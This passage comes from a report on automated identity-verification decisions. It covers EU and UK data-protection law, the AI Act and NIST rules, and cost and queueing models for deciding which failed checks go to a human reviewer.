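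When an exception allows an automated decision, the applicant can still obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the result. The GDPR lists these rights for decisions based on a contract or consent, and the CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide them too.

A person who fails an automated check can't contest much without knowing why she failed. The CJEU addressed this problem in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, summarised in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. In the full judgment, published on BAILII, the Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving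 her an algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

A useful explanation would tell the bank applicant that the software found too little resemblance between her selfie and an eight-year-old licence photograph, and that a better-lit selfie or a newer document might pass. "Score 57, threshold 60" is accurate but of almost no use to her. A company that objects because the information includes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The judgment deals with trade secrets and other people's data, so it leaves open how much a bank may withhold to avoid teaching impostors how to pass the check.

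The EU's 2026 Omnibus on AI changed the AI Act but not Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a separate package, to rewrite Article 22 so that a bank could rely on the contract ground even if a person could have made the same decision. The original text applies unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt that change, so a service should check the consolidated GDPR before it relies on the contract ground.

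### The same refusal under UK law

The UK replaced Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, so a refusal in January still falls under Article 22 as it stood before the change. A&O Shearman's *Key Data Protection Changes Under The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* identifies the regulations that brought the new rules into force.

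Under the Act, software makes a decision alone if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. As before, a decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains both tests in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The guidance lists access to a bank account as something to consider, and treats approval or refusal of a public benefit as a legal effect. Nobody at the bank saw the woman's application, so the refusal is very likely a significant decision by software alone.

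The reform's looser rules may not help the bank much, because the Act keeps a prohibition for special category data. The ICO's *How do we process biometric data lawfully?* requires anyone using biometric recognition to identify a special category condition as well as an ordinary lawful basis. Its *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* allows solely automated decisions using this data only on the basis of explicit consent, a contract or legal authority. Relying on a contract or legal authority also requires meeting one of 23 substantial public interest conditions.

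The Act's consent condition requires the decision to be based entirely on data whose processing the applicant has explicitly consented to. A tick-box that covers only the selfie probably does not meet this condition if the refusal was also based on her licence and official records.

A second restriction, which a bank might not expect, applies to "recognised legitimate interest", a new lawful basis that the Act created for approved purposes such as preventing crime. Organisations that use this basis need not weigh their interests against the individual's, but they may not rely on it, even in part, for a significant decision that software makes alone. A bank that uses it for fraud checks has to keep those checks out of its automated refusals or find another basis.

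Even if the bank meets these conditions, it must provide safeguards by giving the woman information about the decision and letting her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) specifies that the information must be about her own case, so a privacy notice about how the system generally works is not enough. The bank must act on her request without undue delay and within a month, but can take up to two more months if the request is complex.

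These duties apply to acceptances as well as refusals. The Act's separate rules for law enforcement cover only decisions with an *adverse* effect, but the general rules have no such limit. If the example service operated in the UK and its decisions were significant, it would therefore have to give information to the 9.8 million people it accepts as well as the 198,990 it refuses, although most of those accepted will never ask for a person to be involved.

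The service could avoid the automated-decision rules by involving a person in each decision, but the ICO's draft requires that person to act before the service applies the decision, while it can still change. Designing the system beforehand does not count, and spot checks are not enough because the unchecked decisions remain fully automated. Reviewing the 198,990 refusals before they take effect, at five minutes each, would take about 16,600 hours a year, or 11 reviewers. The rules would then no longer cover the refusals, but they would still cover the acceptances.

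The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026, and its consultation (2026) closed on 29 May. Its guidance index, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), explains that the final version will replace the earlier guidance and inform a statutory code of practice. That code stems from regulations that took effect on 12 May, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so a service should not base its whole process on the draft's exact wording. A new statutory procedure for data protection complaints began on 19 June, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

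### Questions the courts have left open

Both analyses assumed that a failed face comparison is the kind of decision these laws cover. Article 22 of the GDPR supports this assumption because it covers automated processing in general and mentions profiling as one form of it. The CJEU's broad reading of "decision" supports it too. A provider could still argue that a face comparison isn't covered, because it only estimates whether two pictures show the same person. The GDPR's introductory text describes software that evaluates personal aspects such as someone's work, finances or reliability.

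The ICO distinguishes between software that makes a decision and software that only applies a rule a person has already set. A shop's software that accepts only certain payment cards is applying such a rule. Checking whether a passport chip carries a valid signature seems similar. A person also sets the threshold for a face match, but the software has to analyse the applicant's face before it can apply that threshold. It is therefore safer to treat scored checks of faces and documents as covered.

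How significant a failed check is may depend on what happens next. If the bank lets the woman take another selfie or visit a branch, it can argue that the failure only delayed her. That argument is reasonable for someone who lives near a branch and already has an account, but weak for someone who needs the new account to receive her first wages on Friday. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably identify the people whom a decision seriously affects, which few banks could do from an application form.

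The CJEU also set no numerical threshold for when a decision draws "strongly" on a score. A bank that refuses 99% of applicants who fail verification is close to the facts in SCHUFA. A bank that investigates each failure and accepts 40% of those applicants has a much better argument that its own staff make the decisions.

### The AI Act and one-to-one verification

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and places its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses. The list includes remote biometric identification, in which software compares someone's face with a database to find out who they are, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. It explicitly excludes biometric verification used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The bank's comparison of one selfie with one licence is therefore excluded.

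Some providers also compare each new face with those of all earlier applicants to find people who apply under several names. This does more than confirm an applicant's claimed identity, so the exclusion may not cover it. A provider could still argue that the search is not *remote* identification because an applicant who takes a selfie is actively involved. The relying service's wider system may be high-risk for another reason, for example if it assesses creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits.

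Where Article 14 applies, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output and stop it. Talia Gillis, in ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"*, highlighted the 2021 draft's requirement that a person be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. The final Act kept this requirement. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses.

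Gillis objects that rules of this kind test only the algorithm, although the people who use it also affect the outcome. A reviewer can bias a fair system's results, so she argues that regulators should require tests of the algorithm and its reviewers together. The experiments in which on-screen labels swayed people's judgement of faces support her argument.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The GDPR applies in the meantime, including to the one-to-one checks that the AI Act leaves off its list.

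### Who has to follow the US rules

Federal agencies must follow NIST's identity guidelines, and they pass the requirements on to providers through contracts. Private banks have no general duty to follow them. If the woman were applying to a federal agency, she could rely on the guidelines' provisions for trusted referees and redress. At a bank, her rights depend on banking law and on the state she lives in.

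California has the most developed state rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that use. Those rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. They also cover opening a deposit account, which counts as a financial service. The business must tell people before it uses the technology, explain the result if they ask, and let them opt out. It can usually refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision.

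California's privacy law may give none of these protections to an applicant whom a bank refuses, because it exempts personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already governs, including much of what banks collect from their customers. The law also doesn't cover government agencies, because it regulates businesses. It is more likely to help someone whom a letting company or an employer rejects after an identity check.

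Other governments have gone further for the most serious decisions. Gillis cites a Canadian directive that requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency's decision has a high impact.

### What makes a person's involvement real

In April 2023 rulings on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what counts as human involvement. Uber had closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its risk staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or how qualified they were. In the other case, the court ordered Ola to tell drivers more about its automated decisions, including its use of fraud scores.

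The Uber ruling was based on the evidence in one dispute and does not bind courts in other countries. It is still relevant to identity services, because a company that claims a person made a decision may have to prove what that person did. The ICO recommends keeping a record of the person's actions.

Regulators broadly agree on what to look for. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses examples in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) to show how reviewers can have a formal role but little influence. The paper offers no legal interpretation.

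A reviewer must have the **authority** to change the result in practice. Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups. Its advisers were formally allowed to override the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. A reviewer at the bank has this authority only if they can accept the woman who scored 57 without risking a reprimand if she turns out to be an impostor. Under the UK Act, ordinary organisations have to show that someone used the opportunity to accept, reject or influence a decision. For the intelligence services, a decision is not entirely automated as long as a person has that opportunity.

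**Information.** The ICO expects reviewers to consider the data behind a decision and anything the applicant adds. If a separate provider runs the check and sends the bank only the word "fail", the bank's employee has nothing to review. She needs the selfie, the document images, the results of the record checks and the reason for the failure, and the bank's contract with the provider has to give her access to them. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes the opposite case in recruitment, in which a manager rejects a candidate with one click because an automated score was low. The ICO does not regard this as meaningful involvement, even if the manager carefully considers the candidates who succeed.

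**Time.** None of these rules sets a minimum review time per case. At one minute per case, the example service could have two or three people review all its refusals instead of 11, but they would have little time to do more than confirm the software's result. Australia's Robodebt scheme used mismatched income data to demand repayments from welfare recipients. According to the EDPS, staff were responsible for checking the debt notices, but managers set volume targets, and many employees processed notices without a proper review.

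The ICO expects reviewers to have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. California's rules require a reviewer to know how to interpret the output, to analyse it with other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. As a cautious default, the EDPS suggests that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it were deciding alone.

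How often staff agree with the software is one sign of this, but the rate must be interpreted carefully. The EDPS cites an audit which found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. At the example service, reviewers who agreed with 95% of acceptances would overrule far too many, because almost every acceptance is correct. If they agreed with 95% of refusals, they would overturn at most about 9,950. Since 99,000 of the refused applicants are genuine, at least 89,000 genuine applicants would still be turned away after human review.

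Reviewers with authority, information, time and training may still judge badly. The legal tests mostly concern the conditions in which reviewers work, not how often they are right. The EDPS sets a stricter standard by defining meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions. A service can satisfy every item on the ICO's list without meeting that definition, and finding out whether it does would require testing its reviewers' accuracy.

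## Deciding which cases go to a person

Even accurate reviewers help little if the wrong cases reach them. A service where people review only some applications needs a routing rule, which determines whether the software accepts an applicant, refuses them or refers the case to a person.

Engineers have to build in a way for software to refer unusual cases to a person. The EDPS's TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists the belief that software will do this by itself among several flawed assumptions about automation. Software may not detect that a case is beyond its capability, and even when it registers high uncertainty, it will still make a decision unless it has an explicit way to defer.

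Four rules cover most of the possibilities, and a service can combine them.

| Cases referred | Errors that reach a person | Errors that do not |
|---|---|---|
| A middle band of scores | Genuine applicants just below the threshold, and lookalikes just above it | Forged licences with the impostor's own photograph, and genuine applicants with very low scores |
| Every refusal | All wrong refusals | All wrong acceptances |
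| Cases with a risk sign or a certain type of document | Known kinds of fraud, and documents that the software reads badly | New kinds of fraud, and errors in ordinary-looking applications |
| A random sample | A few errors of every kind | Most errors, because the sample is small |

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an applicant is genuine, given everything the software has found out about her. Let *A* be the cost of a wrong acceptance, *R* the cost of a wrong refusal and *T* the cost of the reviewer's time. The reviewer makes mistakes too, accepting a share *a* of impostors and refusing a share *r* of genuine applicants. The expected cost of each choice is then:

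- Accept: (1 − *p*) × *A*
- Refuse: *p* × *R*
- Review: *T* + (1 − *p*) × *a* × *A* + *p* × *r* × *R*

The service should make whichever choice costs least. Suppose a wrong acceptance costs 1,000, a wrong refusal 100 and a review 5, and the reviewer misjudges 10% of impostors and 10% of genuine applicants.

| Chance that the applicant is genuine | Accept | Refuse | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 99 | 15.9 |
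| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.5, if the reviewer accepts only 2% of impostors | 500 | 50 | 20 |

At 0.9, a review costs about a quarter as much as either automatic decision. At 0.5, where the software is least sure, a review costs 60, which is more than a refusal. Impostors whom the reviewer lets through account for 50 of that, and her time for only 5. Cutting her wrong acceptances to 2% reduces the cost to 20, so better reviewers make it worthwhile to refer people whom the service would otherwise refuse.

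Setting the cost of a review equal to each of the other costs gives the range of *p* in which review is cheapest:

- Lower limit: (*T* + *aA*) / ((1 − *r*)*R* + *aA*)
- Upper limit: ((1 − *a*)*A* − *T*) / ((1 − *a*)*A* + *rR*)

With the numbers above, the range runs from 0.55 to 0.98. With the better reviewer it runs from 0.23 to 0.98.

These results depend heavily on *R*, which organisations are likely to set too low. A bank that wrongly refuses a customer loses some business and perhaps handles a phone call, but the customer may lose a tenancy or a month's wages, which don't appear in the bank's accounts. Suppose the bank counts only its own loss and sets *R* at 10. At *p* = 0.9, the expected loss then appears to be 9 for a refusal and 15.9 for a review, so the bank refuses everyone in that position, although nine in ten are genuine. An agency or regulator that checks a routing rule should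 ask whose losses *R* includes.

Chow's rule (1970) is the simplest version of this calculation. It assigns a loss of 1 to both kinds of error and a fixed loss *c* to a referral, whatever the reviewer decides. The expected loss is 1 − *p* for accepting and *p* for refusing, so the software should refer the case when both exceed *c*, that is, when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, people review the cases where *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8.

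*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) fairly objects that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which they never are in practice. But the rule needs less precision than this suggests, because the software only has to know which side of each limit a case falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If *c* is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. A service therefore needs reliable estimates near its two limits and can tolerate rough ones elsewhere.

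### Reviewing every refusal

Under a rule that many people would find reassuring, software could accept applicants but only a person could refuse them. At the example service, this rule would send 198,990 cases a year to review, which would take about 11 reviewers at five minutes per case. Reviewers who were wrong 10% of the time would accept 89,100 of the 99,000 genuine applicants whom the software refused. They would also accept 9,999 impostors, compared with the 10 that the software accepted on its own.

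At the costs above, reviewing all the refusals would cost about 12 million, of which 10 million comes from accepted impostors. Leaving the refusals in place would cost 9.9 million in wrong refusals. Review lowers the total cost only if reviewers accept fewer than about 8% of the impostors they see. At 2%, they would accept about 2,000 impostors, and the total would fall to 4 million.

Real reviewers might reach that lower figure, since many random impostors are easy to spot. But impostors would also adapt. If every failed check goes to a person, an impostor who cannot beat the software can prepare a story for the reviewer about a broken camera or a recent illness, or offer a bribe. Temoshok and colleagues note that collusion is possible wherever staff can intervene in a decision, and they require providers to have controls against it.

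The calculation also covers only the face comparison. A document check at the NIST limit could reject up to 990,000 genuine applicants, and reviewing those cases would take another 55 people. A service that promises to review every refusal should first work out how many refusals its whole process produces.

The service can fix many of these failures without a reviewer by asking for another photograph. If half of the wrongly refused applicants passed on a second attempt, it would restore 49,500 of them. If the 99,990 refused impostors also tried again with the same chance of success, about 10 more would get in. Impostors who learn from the first attempt would do better, so the service has to limit retries. But it makes sense to refer people to a reviewer only after a retry has failed.

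### Reviewing a band of scores

Online platforms face a similar problem when they decide which posts to remove. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) reports that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023. Platforms commonly set two thresholds. Software removes posts that score above the higher one, keeps those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person.

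An identity service can do the same. If it referred everyone who scored between 55 and 60 to a reviewer, that would include the woman who scored 57 against a threshold of 60. Suppose that half of the genuine applicants the example service refuses fall in that band, along with 5 in every 10,000 impostors. The band then contains 49,500 genuine applicants and 50 impostors.

| Rule | Cases reviewed | Reviewers needed | Genuine applicants restored | Extra impostors accepted | Total cost |
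|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone below 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 million |
| Review every refusal | 198,990 | 11 | 89,100 | 9,999 | 12.0 million |
| Review scores from 55 to 60 | 49,550 | 3 | 44,550 | 5 | 5.7 million |

Reviewing only the cases in the band restores half as many people as reviewing every refusal, with about a quarter of the staff and hardly any extra impostors accepted. The proportions are invented, and impostors who choose victims who look like them would be concentrated in the band. If the band held 11 times as many impostors, reviewers would accept 55 instead of 5, which is still a small number.

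In this band, 999 applicants in 1,000 are genuine because genuine applicants are so common overall, so a score near the threshold does not mean an even chance that the applicant is genuine. Under the cost rule, the service would accept everyone in the band without review. The 50 impostors would cost 50,000, whereas reviewing the band would cost about 748,000, mainly because reviewers would refuse 4,950 genuine people. However, accepting everyone would mean lowering the threshold to 55, which would raise the false match rate to 6 in 10,000 and exceed NIST's limit. A service bound by that limit therefore has a reason to use reviewers here, even though nearly all the applicants are genuine.

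To decide sensibly which band of scores to send to a person, a service must convert each score into a probability that the applicant is an impostor. This requires an estimate of how many applicants are impostors and records of how genuine applicants and impostors score in practice. A vendor's test results supply only part of this, because the impostors in a test are usually other volunteers.

Lykouris and Weng also question whether borderline cases are always the best use of a reviewer. Some kinds of case look clear on average but vary a great deal, and a reviewer can learn something from them that the software could not. For example, the software may rate an applicant as a probable fraud because her surname doesn't match the records, but a reviewer can settle the matter in a minute by checking her marriage certificate. A blurred selfie may have a borderline score, but a reviewer is unlikely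 to learn anything more by looking at the same image.

Researchers on "learning to defer" try to build this comparison into the software, so that it refers the cases that people are more likely to get right. This requires records of reviewers' decisions on many cases where the correct answer is known, and few organisations have them. Alves (2023) found no public dataset of this kind for financial fraud and created an artificial one, *FiFAR*, with 50 simulated analysts. Simulated analysts are useful for comparing methods, but a service would need its own reviewers' results before trusting software to refer cases this way.

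### Errors that the software is sure about

Referring a band of scores to a person can catch only the errors that the software is unsure about. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain this using the margin, which is the software's confidence in a decision, with a minus sign if the decision is wrong. If the software refers every case in which its confidence is below *τ*, a person sees the wrong decisions with margins between −*τ* and 0 but never those with margins of −*τ* or lower.

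Sending only borderline scores to a person misses errors with very high or very low scores. An impostor who puts his own photograph on a stolen licence might score 95, which no sensible review band around 60 would include. Widening the band to include him would also bring in most genuine applicants. The software might also crop a genuine applicant's licence portrait badly and refuse her with a score of 12, as low as a stranger's.

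Confident errors may also be more common in some groups of people than in others. Jones and colleagues trained standard models on five sets of photographs, X-rays and text, then let each model abstain on the cases it was least confident about. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose in all five. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results were much worse:

- In a set of portraits where the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy for this group *fell* as the model abstained more.
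- In three other sets, including chest X-rays, it rose at some levels of abstention and fell at others.
- In a set of sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model abstained on half of all cases, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

The models had learned shortcuts that failed for particular groups. For instance, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube and confidently miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Abstaining helped the groups where the models did worst, but less than it would have if they had spread their abstentions evenly across groups.

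None of these models compared faces to verify identity, and the accuracy figures cover only the cases that each model decided itself, so good reviewers could still narrow the gap on the cases that a model referred. But the same problem applies to identity verification. Suppose a system refers scores from 55 to 60 to a reviewer and automatically refuses lower ones. If a phone camera underexposes darker skin and lowers the score by six points, a woman who would have scored 57 gets 51 and is refused without a review.

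NIST allows results for a demographic group to be up to 25% worse than for the whole population, so a service with an overall false non-match rate of 1% could have a rate of 1.25% for one group. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group after they trained a model to be about equally accurate for all of them. Their method requires a group label for each training example, which a provider may not have. Even so, a service should reduce differences in the software before relying on reviewers to make up for them, and then check who falls below the band as well as who falls inside it.

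### Risk signs and document types

Evidence from outside the face comparison can expose some of its high-confidence errors. Temoshok and colleagues recommend checking for postal addresses that are rented mailboxes, phone or email accounts opened very recently, and unusual numbers of applications in a short time. They also recommend device fingerprinting, which identifies a phone or computer by its hardware and software, so a provider can tell when one phone has submitted forty applications. Providers must also look for signs that the video came from a virtual camera instead of a real one.

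A risk sign must be very specific to justify reviewing people who passed everything else. In the example service, the face comparison accepts 10 impostors, and another 100 might get through with forged licences. These 110 impostors are mixed in with 9.8 million genuine applicants, or about 89,000 for each impostor. Under the cost rule, a review becomes worthwhile when *p* falls to 0.98, or about 60 genuine applicants per impostor. A sign must therefore be about 1,500 times as common among these impostors as among genuine applicants.

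A recently changed phone number is weak evidence of impersonation, since honest people often change numbers. A device used for forty applications may be much stronger evidence. Weaker signs can also add up. If three unrelated signs are each 12 times as common among impostors as among honest applicants, all three together are about 1,700 times as common among impostors. But signs often occur together for innocent reasons. Someone who has just moved to a new country may have a new phone, a new email account and a temporary address.

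A referral also has to give the reviewer something she can detect. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. It assumes that analysts stop 85% of suspicious payments made by someone who has taken over an account, but only 55% of those made in scams where the real customer authorised the payment. No public data support these figures, but the difference is plausible, and a similar one exists in identity checks. A criminal may persuade a real person to verify herself and hand over the account. Her face and licence are genuine, so a reviewer who sees only the images will find nothing wrong, but an agent who speaks to her might notice that somebody is coaching her.

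Referral by document type works best for documents that the software handles badly, such as an older licence design or a foreign identity card with no chip. However, people with unusual documents are often recent immigrants or older people, and they would wait for a decision while everyone else got one in seconds. Error rates do not measure this difference in waiting time. A service that uses this rule should be able to show that its software makes more errors on those documents.

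NIST recommends that people who fail a fraud check in an unattended remote process be able to see a trusted referee. If the provider offers a referee, it must give them a summary of the check's results.

### Matches with earlier applicants

NIST requires human review before a refusal in one case, when a provider searches the faces of earlier applicants for duplicates. Temoshok and colleagues say the provider must not decline an enrolment because of such a search until someone has manually reviewed the result and confirmed that it is not a false match. They give the example of twins who open separate accounts.

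Searching a database is far more likely to produce a false match than comparing a face with one licence. If the software compares a new face with 10 million others at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, it will wrongly match about 1,000 people. NIST allows a false match in no more than 1 search in 1,000. With 10 million faces on file, that requires a false match rate of about 1 in 10 billion per comparison. Providers must test the software on a database at least 90% as large as the one they use or intend to use, because a test on a small database would make the software look much more accurate than it is.

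At NIST's limit, the example service's 10 million searches a year could produce up to 10,000 false matches. Reviewing them would take about 833 hours, or just over half of one person's working year. The rule therefore takes little staff time, and it protects honest applicants from a particularly confusing refusal, in which the service tells them they already have an account.

Since the Australian passport staff got about half of such lists wrong, a reviewer should compare the two sets of documents, addresses and dates of birth as well as the faces. Some true matches are innocent, for example when someone forgot that she had enrolled two years earlier. The NIST rule covers only refusals, so nobody reviews the case if the search fails to find a person who is enrolling for the third time.

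### Random samples

A random sample is a poor way to catch individual impostors. If the example service reviewed 1% of its acceptances, five or six people would examine 98,010 cases a year. The face comparison accepts 10 impostors a year, so the reviewers could expect to see one every ten years. Reviewers with a 10% error rate would also doubt about 9,800 genuine applicants a year, so the service should not let a single reviewer's doubt overturn an acceptance in the sample.

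A random sample of cases is worth sending to a person because every other routing rule leaves some errors permanently undetected. This affects both the measurement of the system's error rates and the routing rule itself. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied software that answers questions and refers doubtful answers to an expert. The software receives feedback on an answer only if it refers it. If its first few answers of a certain kind are right by chance, it may overestimate its reliability on that kind and stop referring them. It then never receives the corrections that would show it was wrong.

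Saketos and colleagues prevent this by designing the software to treat its own decisions as unreliable at every level of confidence until completed reviews provide evidence that it can refer fewer cases. An identity service could do the same with a new driving licence design, reviewing most of these licences at first and fewer once the results are good. Lykouris and Weng instead keep one place in the queue for a case whose answer would be especially informative. Both models assume that experts are always right, but identity reviewers make mistakes, and software that learned from their decisions would learn those mistakes too.

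### When the queue outgrows its staff

The example service's 11 reviewers can check 198,000 cases a year, which is 990 fewer than the number of refusals. The queue would therefore grow slowly even if applications arrived at a steady rate. Arrivals are never steady, and waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average time from referral to decision is the review time divided by the fraction of time the reviewer is free. If a review takes five minutes, the average time to a decision is 25 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 100 minutes when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time.

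A surge in applications causes delays that continue after it ends. Suppose the service employs 14 reviewers, who can handle 21,000 refusals a month and usually receive 16,600. A wave of redundancies then doubles applications, and with them refusals, for one month. At the end of that month, about 12,200 cases are waiting. The reviewers need almost three more months to clear them, during which newly unemployed people wait for a decision on their benefits.

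Fixed thresholds make this worse because the software refers the same share of cases however long the queue is. Lykouris and Weng propose that the software should compare the expected harm of deciding a case automatically with the delay that referring it would cause for everyone behind it. They estimate the delay from the number of similar cases already waiting. Saketos and colleagues prove that the best rule in their model has this form, with a threshold that depends on the backlog.

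Adding the cost of delay to *T* builds the same idea into the cost rule. If the queue is short and a review costs 5, the service should review applicants whose chance of being genuine is between 0.55 and 0.98. If delay adds 20, the range narrows to between 0.66 and 0.96. When a review costs about 73, including delay, the range disappears and the service should decide every case automatically.

This is mathematically sound, but it treats people unequally. An applicant with a 0.6 chance of being genuine gets a review in a quiet week and an automatic refusal in a busy one. She could reasonably object that the length of the queue has nothing to do with her identity. A service can reduce the unfairness by narrowing the range only from the top, so that it accepts more people without review, and keeping the others pending with a date by which someone will look at their case.

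Better scheduling can help analysts handle more alerts in time before any of this becomes necessary. In the Pix simulation, a bank could hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which the payment went through. When analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of alerts expired before anyone handled them. Scheduling the same number of hours around when payments arrived reduced this to 2%.

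The size of the team also affected which routing rule worked best. With six analysts, a rule with fixed thresholds, which blocked the most suspicious payments outright, did better than one that referred fewer cases as the queue grew. That advantage disappeared with three analysts. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how quickly and accurately analysts work, but they are a good reason to test a routing rule at the staffing levels the service will have, including the lowest.

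Every queue also needs a rule for cases that nobody reviews in time. On Pix, an unreviewed payment goes through, which favours the fraudster. In identity verification, an applicant usually has no access while waiting, so a delay has the effect of a refusal even though nobody has decided the case. Managers under pressure may shorten each review instead. At *p* = 0.9, halving the review time saves 2.5 per case, but if the hurried reviewer then accepts 20% of impostors instead of 10%, each case costs another 10.

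## Helping people whom the standard process cannot verify

When an application fails, reviewing the same images again can correct a mistake, but it will not help an applicant who has no accepted document or whose official record still shows her maiden name. Someone has to establish her identity another way, and the right way depends on why the standard process failed.

### Sorting exceptions by cause

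Temoshok and colleagues group exceptions into process failures, technical failures and user errors. A service needs more specific categories to choose a remedy.

| Cause | Example | Would another attempt help? | What is more likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accepted document | A fire destroyed her passport and licence | No | Other evidence, or someone who can vouch for her |
| Data that do not match records | She changed her surname when she married | Not until the record changes | A trusted referee who can examine proof of the change |
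| A face or disability that the capture step handles badly | A tremor blurs every selfie | Rarely | A person comparing her face with the document, or a code sent by post |
| No suitable device | She shares an old phone with a damaged camera | Only on a better device | A visit in person |
| Technical failure | The motor vehicle department's database is down | Yes, once it is working again | An automatic retry and a later deadline |

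A provider can prevent some exceptions that a person would otherwise have to resolve. The NIST standard allows it to accept an expired document if the provider's policy permits this. It can also check details against more than one data source. Temoshok and colleagues describe a source that cannot validate data from one mobile network, which could cause failures across a whole region or economic group. With a second source, the provider might verify many of those people without a referee. Forms also cause failures when they split or shorten a name differently from the official record.

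A retry is useful only if something changes between attempts, and many causes of failure persist. A 1% failure rate would mean that 1 genuine applicant in 10,000 failed twice only if every failure were due to chance. Hantz (2023), in *ETA and States Need to Ensure the Use of Identity Verification Service*, a memorandum from the US Labor Department's inspector general, warned that people with outdated technology or limited technical skills were less likely to submit a photograph good enough to pass. They will probably use the same phone for their second attempt. The memorandum also cites NIST research from 2022 that attributed much of the difference in wrongful rejections between groups to poor photography, including underexposure of dark skin.

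Suppose 60% of the 99,000 genuine applicants the example service refuses had a temporary problem, such as glare, and pass 90% of retries. The other 40% have a lasting problem and pass only 5% of retries.

| Retry | Genuine applicants trying again | Share who pass | Share of those still refused who have a lasting problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99,000 | 56% | 86% |
| Second | 43,560 | 17% | 98% |
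| Third | 36,333 | 6% | Nearly 100% |

The proportions are invented, but any mixture of temporary and lasting problems produces the same pattern. People who can pass do so early, and those who remain are increasingly people for whom the automated check does not work. A service can use its own records to find the point after which another retry mostly wastes applicants' time and gives impostors an extra attempt.

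### What the NIST standard requires

The standard describes several alternatives but makes few of them compulsory.

| Measure | Status under the NIST standard |
|---|---|
| Document how the service handles errors and exceptions | Required |
| Give different routes comparable assurance overall | Required |
| Offer trusted referees at the two lower assurance levels | Recommended |
| Publicise the referee service, train and certify referees, and record each session | Required if the provider uses referees |
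| Let someone vouch for an adult applicant | Recommended |
| Let someone vouch for an applicant under 18 | Required if the provider serves minors |

A provider could therefore meet the standard without employing any referees, as long as it documented what happens to people who fail and offered them redress. An agency that wants referees should require them in the contract and specify which kinds of failure they will handle and how long applicants may have to wait.

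A provider that uses referees must record why each session took place, who the referee was, what evidence the applicant showed, which steps they completed and what the referee decided. A negative decision must include the referee's reasons. These reasons matter if the applicant appeals, and they also show the provider which failures recur. For example, if a hundred sessions in one month concern married names, the record check probably has a problem that referees cannot fix.

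### The alternative routes

The 2025 standard changed the meaning of "trusted referee". NIST's *Use of Trusted Referees*, which explains the previous edition, lists notaries, legal guardians and medical professionals as people who could act on an applicant's behalf. Under the 2025 standard, a referee works for the provider, the relying service or a third party, and decides the case. The standard calls someone who vouches for the applicant an "applicant reference", and this person does not decide the case.

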